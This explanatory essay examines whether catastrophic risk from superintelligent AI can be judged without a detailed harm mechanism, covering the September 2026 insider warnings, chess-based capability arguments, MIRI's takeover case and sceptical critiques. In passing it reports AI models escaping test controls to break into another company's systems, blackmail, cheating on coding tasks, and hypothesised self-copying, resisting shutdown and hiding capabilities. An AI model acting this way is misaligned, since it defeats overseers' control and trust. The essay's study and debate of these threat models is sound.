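# Can catastrophic risk from concentrated advanced intelligence be assessed without a detailed account of the harm?

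## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of millions of deaths or the breakdown of social order, with human extinction as the extreme case. Most people who warn of it are thinking of superintelligence, which is AI that substantially surpasses humans in nearly all intellectual abilities. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence but have not yet succeeded. The people who fear it usually cannot say how it would cause the harm, but they hold that it would be dangerous anyway. Their critics answer that nobody can assess a risk without being able to describe it. The disagreement is partly about AI and partly about evidence, specifically how much anyone must know about a harm before a warning about it deserves belief or a response.

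### The dispute of September 2026

The argument reached a mass audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon posted on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two leading AI companies, and he wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

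Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making an AI's goals and behaviour match what people want), replied that Coxon was correct. He personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) presented all three statements and called them "impossible to validate or appraise", then said that members of Congress needed to know about them.

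Hubinger's figure concerns future superintelligence rather than the chatbots of 2026. NDTV reported that he called the risk from present models low and was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. Incidents involving present models had still made the warning more persuasive. In July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at the AI start-up Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models. Coxon and Hubinger see such incidents as early warning signs. According to Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, some security specialists see them as a faster version of a problem they have fought for decades.

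Many commentators wanted to know how the harm would happen. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that experts fear two broad routes, one in which people use very powerful AI as a weapon and one in which people lose control of it. In the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?*, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, sorted the usual answers from vaguest to most precise. Among the vaguest was that nobody can know, because only a superintelligence could predict what a superintelligence would do. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies from Coxon's colleagues more shocking than the resignation.

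The complaint of vagueness had a second meaning. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, faulted Coxon for offering no emails, screenshots or examples of executives who ignored a warning. That is a demand for evidence about how two companies behave. Leaked emails might fully meet it without helping to explain how AI could kill anyone.

Coxon was also claiming both that many people at the two companies hold this view and that they are right, and the two claims are easy to confuse. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, grants that someone who has worked at both companies can testify to the first claim. Coxon's employment history gives him much less authority on the second.

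### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and risk

An everyday case helps to fix the terms. Take a large tank of propane, a flammable gas, that stands beside a town.

The tank is a hazard: a potential source of harm, considered apart from whether anyone is near enough to suffer it. Exposure is whatever lies within the hazard's reach, here the people who live close by. Vulnerability is how badly the hazard would hurt those it reaches, and it depends on such things as the thickness of their walls and the distance to a hospital. Risk combines the three, and a common formula simply multiplies them:

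R = H × E × V

H is the probability that the hazard turns into a harmful event over some period, E is the number of people exposed, and V is the share of them that the event would kill. Suppose engineers put the chance of a major explosion at 1 in 10,000 per year, 2,000 people live within reach of it, and a tenth of those people would die. The risk is then 0.0001 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 0.02 deaths a year, or one death every fifty years on average, although an explosion would actually kill 200 people at once. If the whole town moves ten kilometres away and the tank stays as full as before, E falls to zero and so does the risk from the tank.

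Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, applied this formula to the September warnings. Exposure is easy to state and, at its largest, includes every human life from the catastrophe until the Sun burns out. For him the problem is H, the hazard, because he thinks "AI" is too imprecise to name one.

V may be harder still. A cellar shelters a family from an explosion up the road, but propane is heavier than air, so a slow leak will pool in that same cellar. Nobody can say how vulnerable the family is without knowing whether the danger is blast or seeping gas. The critics of the September warnings therefore have a point that V can't be given a value without a mechanism. It does not follow that the risk is small, because V is then unknown, not zero.

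Anyone who multiplies the three factors also assumes that they stay constant as the hazard unfolds. That is roughly true for a tank of gas, because escaping gas does not target people. An AI system that could copy itself to new computers, or work out which hospitals had the weakest defences, would change E and V as it acted, so three numbers fixed in advance could badly understate the harm.

### Four levels of detail

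People who ask for detail about a harm may want any of four things, and the propane tank can supply an example of each.

Capability is what a system or actor can do, whatever it intends or is likely to do. A tank holding a hundred tonnes of propane contains enough fuel to release roughly as much energy as a thousand tonnes of TNT. Someone who knew only that about the tank would already have a reason to keep it away from a school. But the same energy, used as intended, would heat about a hundred houses for a year, and the energy figure alone is not enough to tell whether the propane will heat houses or explode.

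A detailed account of the harm must include its mechanism, the physical or social process that does the damage. For example, propane that escapes and mixes with air can ignite all at once, and the heat and pressure can kill people. A social mechanism might be a panic that empties the shops and leaves people without food.

A pathway is a chain of events, described in outline, that leads from the hazard to the harm. For example, a valve corrodes, gas escapes, the cloud flows downhill into the streets, and a boiler flame ignites it. Every pathway includes delivery, the means by which the harmful thing reaches the people it harms. In the town, the slope and the wind deliver the gas, while a nuclear weapon needs an aircraft or a missile to deliver it.

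A scenario is a full account of a pathway, including its actors, steps and timing. For example, a contractor leaves a drain valve open at two in the morning on a still January night. The gas reaches a bakery at half past two and ignites when the baker lights the oven at three.

How much detail a risk assessment needs depends on its purpose. A planner can set a minimum distance between gas tanks and houses knowing only how much gas a tank holds and how it burns. Deciding where to put gas detectors also requires a pathway, meaning an account of how gas could leak and reach something that ignites it. Full scenarios are useful to a fire brigade that wants to rehearse, even though a real fire will probably follow none of them.

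In much of the September argument, people were arguing at different levels. Coxon's warning was almost entirely about capability. He wrote of "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and that would acquire real power and resources. The Axios explainer named mechanisms, including biological and chemical weapons and a cyberattack that cripples infrastructure. It also gave pieces of a pathway, in which an AI evades oversight, copies itself and resists shutdown. It had next to nothing on delivery, such as who would manufacture the pathogen for an AI without a body, or how it would spread. Readers who had asked for a full pathway could fairly say that nobody had given them one, even though the mechanisms had been named.

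None of the four levels requires a view about what an AI would want. A scientist at RAND, an American policy research institute, wrote in Scientific American that their team had set out to detail how AI could cause human extinction. The team asked only whether an attempt could succeed, leaving aside whether an AI would make one.

### Three senses of "concentrated"

The fear is about concentrated intelligence, meaning a large amount of problem-solving ability acting under one direction. Humanity as a whole has a vast amount of problem-solving ability, but it is not concentrated in this sense because it belongs to billions of people who want different things and get in one another's way.

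The clearest case is a single AI that is more capable than any person or organisation and pursues one set of goals. An example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined paperclip maker, which turns all available matter into paperclips because that is its goal.

Intelligence can also concentrate in many coordinated copies of one model. Once a company has trained a model, it can run thousands of copies at once, and the group can be formidable even if no single copy is a genius. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne, speaking to Hall about 10,000 agents working together, called this "the power of the collective". Because the copies share their training, a flaw in one is likely to be in all of them, whereas 10,000 human employees would make different mistakes and some would object.

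AI can also be concentrated under one owner, a firm or state that controls far more of it than anyone else. The AI may do exactly what its owner asks. In that case, better alignment doesn't solve the problem and could make it worse, because a more obedient system gives a malicious owner more power.

Risk from a model and risk from the people who control it can overlap. If one company ran 100,000 copies of one model, an outsider might not know whether to fear the model or the board of directors. But the two risks require different evidence. Testing a model's behaviour reveals little about what its owner will do with it, and studying the owner's legal duties reveals nothing about whether the copies would act together against instructions.

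### Three questions and four positions

Hubinger's sentence about a 10% chance started arguments about whether concern is reasonable, whether anyone can give a probability, and whether to act.

Concern is the easiest to justify. A resident of the town who smells gas has good reason to be concerned, and to look for a leak, before anyone has found one.

A probability needs more support. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a record of predicting one, so a percentage from a laboratory's alignment lead sounds like an expert measurement but isn't one. Some people who give such numbers partly agree. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work in developing AI, has put the chance at 10% to 20%, but told CNN that anyone who offers such an estimate is "really just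 making a wild guess". When the BBC's *Newsnight* asked him about Hubinger's figure, he called it "not unreasonable", according to Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. The two remarks are consistent if the number expresses how uncertain and how worried he is. Inside the laboratories, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The public heard it the way passengers would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Hubinger's figure was not an outlier among specialists, since the typical machine-learning researcher in a 2022 survey gave 5% for extinction or something similarly severe, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*.

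Whether to act depends on more than the probability of disaster, mainly on what the action would sacrifice and whether it would work. The resident who smells gas opens a window without calculating anything, but evacuating the town is a different decision because it disrupts far more. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Someone could accept Hubinger's 10% and still oppose that bill. Nolan reports that, by Coxon's account, Anthropic's staff understand the danger well and keep building because they expect any rival who got there first to be less careful. Someone else could think every such percentage worthless and still support the ban because they believe nobody should run an experiment on this scale without knowing the odds.

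Four positions divide over these questions.

- The capability position is that concern is reasonable, and can be serious enough to warrant action, once a system is far more capable than the people who would have to stop it, even if nobody can say how the harm would come.
- The mechanism position is that until someone describes how the harm would happen, nobody can give a probability or tell a reasonable concern from an idle one, and costly action has nothing to rest on.
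- The precautionary position is that people may be right to act without any probability, provided that the possible harm is grave enough and hard enough to reverse.
- The partial-account position is that an outline of the main pathways, with the capabilities each would need, is enough to judge whether concern is reasonable, to make rough estimates and to choose safeguards, and that a full scenario is unnecessary.

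## The case that capability alone justifies concern

People who believe capability alone justifies concern think that anyone facing a much more intelligent opponent should expect to lack a detailed account of how it would do harm. They usually use chess to explain why. Critics consider the lack of such an account for AI a flaw in the argument.

### The chess argument

In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, imagined playing chess against the former world champion Garry Kasparov. Yudkowsky was a weak player who played about two games a year, and he could not predict where Kasparov would move. If he could, he would play as well as Kasparov, because he could work out what Kasparov would do in his place and do it. A weaker player therefore can't predict all of a stronger player's moves, but Yudkowsky could still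 predict with great confidence that Kasparov would win.

To show where that confidence comes from, Yudkowsky invented a second opponent. Suppose he writes down, for every position, how likely he thinks each of Kasparov's possible moves is, and a computer then picks its moves at random with those probabilities. On every turn, his forecast of the computer's move is the same as his forecast of Kasparov's, but he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov. A move he thought unlikely is probably a blunder if the computer makes it, but if Kasparov makes it, Kasparov has probably seen something Yudkowsky missed. Since he forecasts the same moves for both opponents but expects opposite results, his confidence about the result can't come from his forecasts of the moves.

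It comes from knowing what the player wants and how good the player is. Chess ratings put a number on this. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect this share of the points:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives the chess program Stockfish a rating of 3700, compared with a human record of 2882. Under the Elo formula, that 818-point gap gives Stockfish an expected score of about 0.99 per game against a player with the record rating. The calculation doesn't require knowing any of the moves.

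Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) makes the same point with the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. He notes that this prediction requires the friend to want him to catch the flight, plan well enough to get there and know the city. One reader replied that this was unremarkable, because anyone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. The reader was right, and the example supports Yudkowsky's argument by showing that the reasoning is ordinary. It also shows that the reasoning depends heavily on knowing the thermostat's setting.

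The idea that nobody can foresee what a superior mind will do is an old one. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence, and the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In his account of the episode, reproduced in *Vinge's Law*, Vinge concluded that extrapolation fails once a writer imagines an intelligence greater than their own. He wrote that Mark Twain could have predicted television but a dog never could. Yudkowsky later turned this into a rule that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors.

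Vinge's remark alone gives no reason for fear, because if a superior mind is simply beyond understanding, a forecast of disaster is as baseless as a forecast of paradise. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, rejects that conclusion on the grounds that as a chess program gets stronger, an observer should become less sure of its next move and surer of the final result. The capability position needs Vinge's remark to explain why nobody can supply the scenario that critics ask for, and the chess example to explain why the lack of one is not reassuring.

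Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, argues that a superintelligence might use a method that people would dismiss even if someone showed it to them. Someone in the eleventh century who saw a sketch of an air conditioner would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because they would not know the physics that makes it work. That is possible, but the argument is risky to rely on because people could use it to defend any warning without ever naming a mechanism, so the case has to rest on what people do know about such a system.

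### A country of geniuses

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when a new country appears around 2027. Its 50 million inhabitants are all far more capable than any Nobel prize winner and can take ten mental steps for every one of ours. The country represents the AI he expects companies to build, which could run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

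Amodei thinks the adviser should have five worries. The country might be hostile and able to dominate the world. It might work for anyone, in which case terrorists could hire some of its people. A dictator or a rogue company might control it and use it to seize power. It might trade peacefully but still cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth. It might also set off changes so fast that they destabilise everyone else. Amodei imagines a competent official describing the country as "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century".

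The thought experiment is persuasive because a real adviser would worry about such a country before seeing any invasion plan. Only the first of the five worries depends on what the geniuses want. But a country has its own territory, economy and government, which the data centre may lack. The copies run on hardware and electricity that somebody else controls, and an adviser would want to know early on whether whoever controls them could switch the copies off. Amodei answers a related objection, that the geniuses have no bodies. He says they could take over existing robots or design new ones, and that people already do plenty of work for others they have never met.

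He writes that "we don't need a specific narrow story for how it happens," because intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability are together enough for existential danger. But he denies that disaster is inevitable, or that anyone can show from first principles that it is even probable. Before governments take much stronger action, he wants better evidence of imminent, concrete danger, and enough detail about it to write rules that could work. He therefore accepts the capability argument for concern, but his standard for much stronger government action is closer to what its critics ask for.

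### The claim that everyone would die

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares don't require a detailed account of the harm before acting. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states its thesis, where "it" is superintelligence. They don't claim to know how anyone will build it or how it would kill people. According to Adler's review of the book, they class those questions as "hard calls", because small changes in the world could alter the answer. "Easy calls" concern where a process ends up, such as predicting that an ice cube in a cup of water will melt, even though nobody can trace its molecules.

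*The Problem*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both men work, makes much the same case. AI will not stop at human ability. To finish long and difficult tasks, it must pursue goals tenaciously and work around obstacles, as Stockfish does in chess. A modern AI's goals come from training rather than being written in by engineers, and they will probably not be the ones the engineers intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and more control, so a superintelligence would take both from us. It would not need to hate anyone to do this, just as builders don't hate the crabgrass they clear from a construction site.

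MIRI's minimum case is a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than normal, or about two hundred years of thinking a week. It concedes that they would have to wait for experiments, so their work would not speed up as much as their thinking. It still expects them to win any conflict, for the same reason a modern army would defeat a medieval one. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively.

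The ice cube comparison is weaker than it looks. People can predict that an ice cube will melt because they have tested the physics and watched many ice cubes melt. Nobody has seen how a world with a superintelligence ends up, and the two sides disagree about where it would end up.

### The comparison with animals

History contains something closer to a precedent, although the weaker side was not human. Geoffrey Hinton has said that anyone who wants to know what life is like when you are not the most intelligent species should ask a chicken. MIRI notes that once people had cars, they stopped trading with horses for their labour and turned many of the surplus animals into glue.

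These cases are better examples than chess because they happened in the open world. Hens could not anticipate wire cages, antibiotics or refrigerated lorries, and being unable to describe a factory farm did not protect them from one. Factory farming also did not require humans to bear hens any malice.

But people have exterminated some species, spent fortunes protecting others and kept dogs as companions. Greater intelligence lets humans decide what happens to animals, but their decisions depend on what they want. Chickens also had no part in creating humans, whereas people choose how to train an AI. Hinton himself has pointed out that a baby gets its way with its more intelligent mother. It succeeds because she cares about it, so this example also depends on what the more intelligent party wants.

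### The argument in numbered steps

Amodei, Hinton and MIRI differ greatly in how worried they are, but their arguments share a structure.

1. An AI system, or a group of systems acting together, will have a large advantage in capability over everyone who might need to stop it.
2. Its aims, or those of whoever directs it, will conflict with the survival or basic interests of most people.
3. It will have the means to act on the world on a large scale.
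4. People will have no effective defence, because they will not notice the danger in time or will not be able to stop it.

Therefore a catastrophe will follow, by some route or other.

The argument refers only to "some route or other", so the missing scenario does little to weaken it. Critics who show that one story about a stolen virus could not work have ruled out one route, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that route. Mathematicians often prove that something exists without identifying it. In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to join two opposite sides of the board. A game can't end in a draw, and an extra stone never hurts the player who has it. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then use the same method to win. The sure way to win must therefore belong to the first player, though the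 proof doesn't show what the winning moves are.

The proof works because the rules of Hex are exact, and none of the four premises is nearly as firm. If any one of them is false, the argument fails, however clever the AI may be. A vastly superior system that wants what people want is no threat, and neither is a hostile one that people can reliably switch off. (The system might still do harm in ways this argument doesn't cover, such as mass unemployment.)

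The four premises can also be used to work out how confident someone must be in each to reach the well-known estimates of extinction risk. If the premises are equally likely, each judged on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and this is the only way AI could cause extinction, then a 10% chance of extinction, the figure that Evan Hubinger's warning made famous, requires a probability of only about 56% for each premise. Someone can therefore doubt every premise and still be seriously concerned. MIRI's 90% requires near certainty about each premise, with a probability of more than 97%.

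Machines have overtaken people at a great many tasks, which supports the first premise. MIRI overstates how quickly this happens when it says that AI vastly outstrips humans at a skill as soon as it can do it at all, or very soon afterwards. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*, one reader called this false for chess, Go, mathematics and writing code, and asked whether "very soon" could really mean up to ten years. Another agreed that the wording was hyperbolic. Machines that improve more slowly still end up ahead, so the objection matters more to the fourth premise, because people who get ten years with weaker systems can use them to work out defences.

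The second premise causes the most disagreement. Timothy Gowers (2026), a mathematician and Fields medallist, recalls in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that his main argument in a January 2025 debate with Yudkowsky was that an AI could not want to kill everyone unless it had wants. He now counts the arguments he used then among those that make people who have studied the subject roll their eyes. MIRI answers that an AI has a goal, in the sense that matters, if it keeps changing the world in ways that bring about a particular result, whether or not it has feelings. *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* likewise compares an AI that aims for a state of the world with a chess program that aims for checkmate. *Chess bots do not have goals* disputes the comparison, partly because nobody can build a training environment as complex as the real world.

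Amodei objects that MIRI assumes an AI that single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. He says Anthropic's researchers find that, in practice, models pick up a messier range of human-like personas from human writing. This doesn't entirely reassure him, because a model might conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to defeat all the other players, or might take a moral idea to a murderous extreme. The second premise could therefore be true even if MIRI is wrong about why.

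The third premise is largely a prediction about companies. MIRI grants that an AI buried deep underground with no network connection could do no harm, but nobody would pay to build one, and developers give their systems access to the world to make them useful. The fourth premise depends heavily on the first two. MIRI expects a superintelligence to hide what it can do until it is ready to strike, and perhaps to try several routes at once, which only a system that was both very capable and hostile would do.

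### What concentration adds

The world already contains far more than 50 million clever people, but no security adviser reports them to a head of state as a single threat, because their ability is not concentrated. If they were all under one direction, they would not use any of that ability to oppose each other.

This affects the first and fourth premises most. Advantage is relative, so if ten equally capable systems served ten different owners, none would have much advantage over the others. Some could also help people defend themselves. MIRI doubts that such a balance would last, because a superintelligence would see a second one with different goals as a threat and would try to prevent or remove it. Its success would depend on how far ahead it was when the second appeared, and a lead of a few weeks might not be enough.

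People might not be able to match a more capable AI even by working together. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* suggests that the chess program AlphaZero could easily beat all of humanity combined, although nobody has tested this. The paper also notes that being unbeatable at chess has not made AlphaZero all-powerful.

If one owner controls the AI, the conflicting aims in the second premise can be the owner's, so even a perfectly obedient system could satisfy all four premises. Amodei takes the danger from such an owner as seriously as the danger from the AI itself. MIRI thinks no owner would stay in charge of an artificial superintelligence for long, and that the system would end up controlling its owner.

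### How far the chess analogy goes

Chess has fixed rules, a known opponent and a defined win, and the contest that people fear has none of these.

A game's fixed rules determine how much skill matters. A world champion beats a beginner at chess but only draws with a careful child at noughts and crosses, and has no edge at roulette. Yudkowsky grants the point about noughts and crosses but replies that the real world is a much richer game than chess, which gives the cleverer side more room to surprise the other. Unlike a chess program, a superintelligence could also act outside the rules. MIRI adds that people could think of a hundred possible attacks and still have covered only a small fraction of them. The real world does offer more moves, but it also contains slow experiments, accidents and missing information, as MIRI acknowledges in its remark about grocery shopping. Chess players also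 start with equal forces. An engine's ability to beat a grandmaster after giving up two pawns doesn't show that it could win from a position as poor as an AI's might be.

Stockfish's rating summarises a long record of games, but a superintelligence has no such record. MIRI partly avoids this problem by defining superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". People would almost certainly lose a war against such an AI, but only because the definition already includes being better at war. The uncertainty is then about whether anyone will build one. An AI that was far better than people at science but no better at fighting would be superintelligent in the usual sense, and it would still be necessary to argue that it would win.

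The most important difference is that chess has a defined win. One player's victory is the other's defeat, so anyone who expects Kasparov to get what he wants must also expect his opponent to lose. Yudkowsky's example of a drive to the airport uses the same reasoning, but there the passenger catches his flight, because the driver wanted that too. Both examples support only the prediction that a very capable agent will get what it wants. The second premise, that this is bad for someone else, holds in chess because of the rules.

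MIRI argues for that premise without relying on chess. It says that most of the goals an AI might have would be very bad for people, and that not knowing which goal it will have doesn't make good and bad outcomes equally likely, just as a lottery player can either win or lose but doesn't have a 50% chance of winning. MIRI is right that ignorance doesn't mean even odds. But a lottery's odds come from a random draw, and developers don't pick an AI's goals at random from all possible goals, since they train it on human writing and correct it when it misbehaves.

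MIRI argues that training is an unreliable way to pass on a goal. Evolution selected humans only for reproduction, but they came to love sweet and fatty food, a taste that guided them to good nutrition until they learned to make junk food. Similarly, an AI might learn something that only resembles what its trainers wanted, and the difference might not show until it had options they never tested. If so, good behaviour from today's models, which lack those options, is limited evidence about how a superintelligence would behave.

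## The case that a risk without a mechanism cannot be assessed

Critics of the capability argument ask what would count as strong evidence that a superintelligence would be safe, if good behaviour from today's models is only weak evidence. This is one of several objections. The critics disagree about how dangerous AI is, and some of their objections are much harder to answer than others.

### Nothing would count against it

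Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, called the fear of extinction from AI unscientific in an essay his firm, a16z, published in June 2023. He asked, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" and how anyone would know when they were getting into a danger zone. He wrote that the usual reply was that he couldn't prove extinction wouldn't happen.

His test comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific claim must rule something out, so that an observation could show it to be false. The claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone by some route is falsifiable in principle, because it rules out a world in which a superintelligence exists and people survive. But nobody can test the claim until someone builds a superintelligence, and if the claim is true, nobody will survive to record the result.

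Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this charge against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three run Mechanize, an AI company, and open by saying that critics tell them their work will destroy the world. They want predictions about the weaker systems that come before a hostile superintelligence, and agree that it would be unreasonable to ask to see the superintelligence itself. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can tell others where to point their telescopes tonight. Barnett and his colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make them behave in a friendly way, and then maintained that their theory had been compatible with both all along.

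The book's online appendix lists bad behaviour by real models as signs that AIs have alien drives. The examples include blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and a chatbot calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that these are all human vices, so they fit a theory of human-like drives better.

The best reply is that the capability argument does make some predictions about weaker systems. MIRI expects an AI trained to finish difficult tasks to work around obstacles, including those meant to contain it. In November 2025 the Mechanize essay said that people rarely, if ever, catch AIs plotting to kill everyone. That was still true in July 2026, but by then OpenAI's models had got round their controls during a test and broken into another company's systems. MIRI's theory predicts that sort of behaviour, but so does the theory that AI companies are building over-eager software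 and will gradually fix it. If two theories make the same predictions about every system short of superintelligence, no test on those systems can show which is right, and each is as unfalsifiable as the other. Andreessen's own assurance that AI will never want to kill anyone, because it isn't alive, has the same weakness.

A claim that nobody can test in advance may still be true, so the objection is to high confidence in it. It is hard to see how anyone could justify the 90% probability that MIRI's leaders give unless they had a record of successful predictions that their opponents got wrong.

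### The demand for a model

In April 2023, Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, asked on his blog Marginal Revolution for a refereed paper with a formal model, or at least a calibration (a model with its numbers fitted to data), showing that the risk was fairly high. He had asked GPT-4 for one and then well-informed people, one of whom immediately answered "zero". He had also looked at three of the usually cited papers and thought none came close. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* reproduces his remarks on the EconTalk podcast, where he pointed out that people who worry about COVID or climate change can show their models. Others can then object to the assumptions and test the results against data.

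Cowen granted that the missing paper doesn't make the warnings wrong. But he argued that if the chance of catastrophe were 30% or more, somebody should be able to model the basic mechanics, and he invited readers to think about why nobody had.

Richard Ngo, then on OpenAI's governance team, agreed that alignment researchers had written too few formal papers, but said a formal model would not shed much light. He meant his own paper to show that the danger was a credible scientific hypothesis. He thought people who accepted that would want to investigate it whether they put the chance at 10% or 90%. One forum reader built a small model in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once the AI's skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee it. He sent it to Cowen, and they agreed that it was cool but wasn't evidence. Another reader said that any mathematics at this stage would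 be a "pretense of knowledge", a phrase made famous by Friedrich Hayek, whom Cowen likes to invoke.

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) give the most developed reply in *Extinction Risks from AI*. They consider the hypothesis that almost any goal, if pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, without taking a side on whether it is true. They ask what a formal model would need to include to test particular arguments for the hypothesis. Each requirement they identify makes the model considerably more complicated, so a useful one might be exceedingly difficult to build. Current scientific methods might therefore be unable to show whether the danger is real.

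If Kovarik and colleagues are right, Cowen can't infer much from the missing paper, because it would be missing whether or not the danger is real. But their result is just as much a problem for people who are nearly certain of disaster, since they have no scientific way to assess the risk either. Economists have also begun to write the kind of paper Cowen wanted. *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner discussed in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, sets out scenarios for growth and extinction after superintelligent AI arrives.

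### Numbers without a basis

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the probabilities themselves. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they ask what readers would do if the two of them announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. Readers would ask for the evidence, which Narayanan and Kapoor think people have forgotten to do with AI. They know of only three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic.

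One way to assess a risk is to count past cases. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Extinction by AI has no such class. People have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but none of these helps anyone judge whether companies will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

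Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a theory, as scientists do for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to end farming. Asteroid impacts are purely physical, but the unknowns with AI are technical progress and how people govern it, and no accepted theory covers those.

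The last is to rely on a forecaster's judgement and track record. Judgements vary enormously: in a months-long tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put extinction by 2100 at 3% and the median specialist forecaster at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor show that track records can't settle who is right. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event, and a second is identical except that she never goes below 1%. She will overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousand times over. Call her floor ε, so that ε = 0.01, and let the true probabilities be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The two forecasters then differ on only a fraction ε of events. With the logarithmic score, a standard way of marking forecasts, the average gap on those events is roughly ε, so the gap across all events is roughly ε². The random noise in an average of N scores is about √(0.1/N). For the noise to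 be much smaller than the gap, N must be on the order of

1/ε⁴ = 100,000,000

Nobody will ever make a hundred million forecasts, and with the Brier score, which uses squared errors, the figure is about a trillion. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to err on the high side.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and that an expert's feeling that the risk is about 10% doesn't provide one. They don't object to assigning a probability to a unique event in itself. They think limits on AI development would probably increase the danger, and they want governments to reject such limits and choose policies that do good even if the risk is negligible.

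In a comment on the newsletter AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander accepted that the forecasts were unreliable but pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can confidently say that restrictions would increase it. He wanted policies that would help whether the risk is small or large. This is a good reply to the newsletter's policy advice, but it does not answer its criticism of the forecasts. Another reader added to that criticism, arguing that the chance of an asteroid strike has a clear meaning if nobody tries to prevent it, but that AI has no equivalent baseline, because making a system do what its owner wants is both a safety measure and an ordinary part of building a product.

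### Whether uncertainty is reassuring

About two weeks before he asked for a model, Cowen published an essay that the Free Press later reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023). He argued that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, and that nobody can foresee what AI will do. He thought the right attitude was "radical agnosticism", in which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". He also suspected that imagining the future makes people gloomy because it is easier to describe destruction than to picture how a changed world would work.

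Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He summarised the fallacy as the argument that we have no idea what will happen and therefore it will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, he argued, nobody would be comforted by having no idea what to expect.

Alexander tried three readings of Cowen and rejected each. If Cowen meant that new inventions have a good record, because about a hundred major ones haven't killed humanity, someone could instead count the dozen or so times that a more intelligent species of early human replaced its predecessor, which gives a replacement rate near 100%. If he meant that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes, then the starship would become safer whenever someone thought of another harmless reason for its visit. If he meant that anything unproven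 has zero chance of being true, the same rule would justify the doctors who said early in 2020 that the new coronavirus didn't spread between people, since no study had yet shown that it did.

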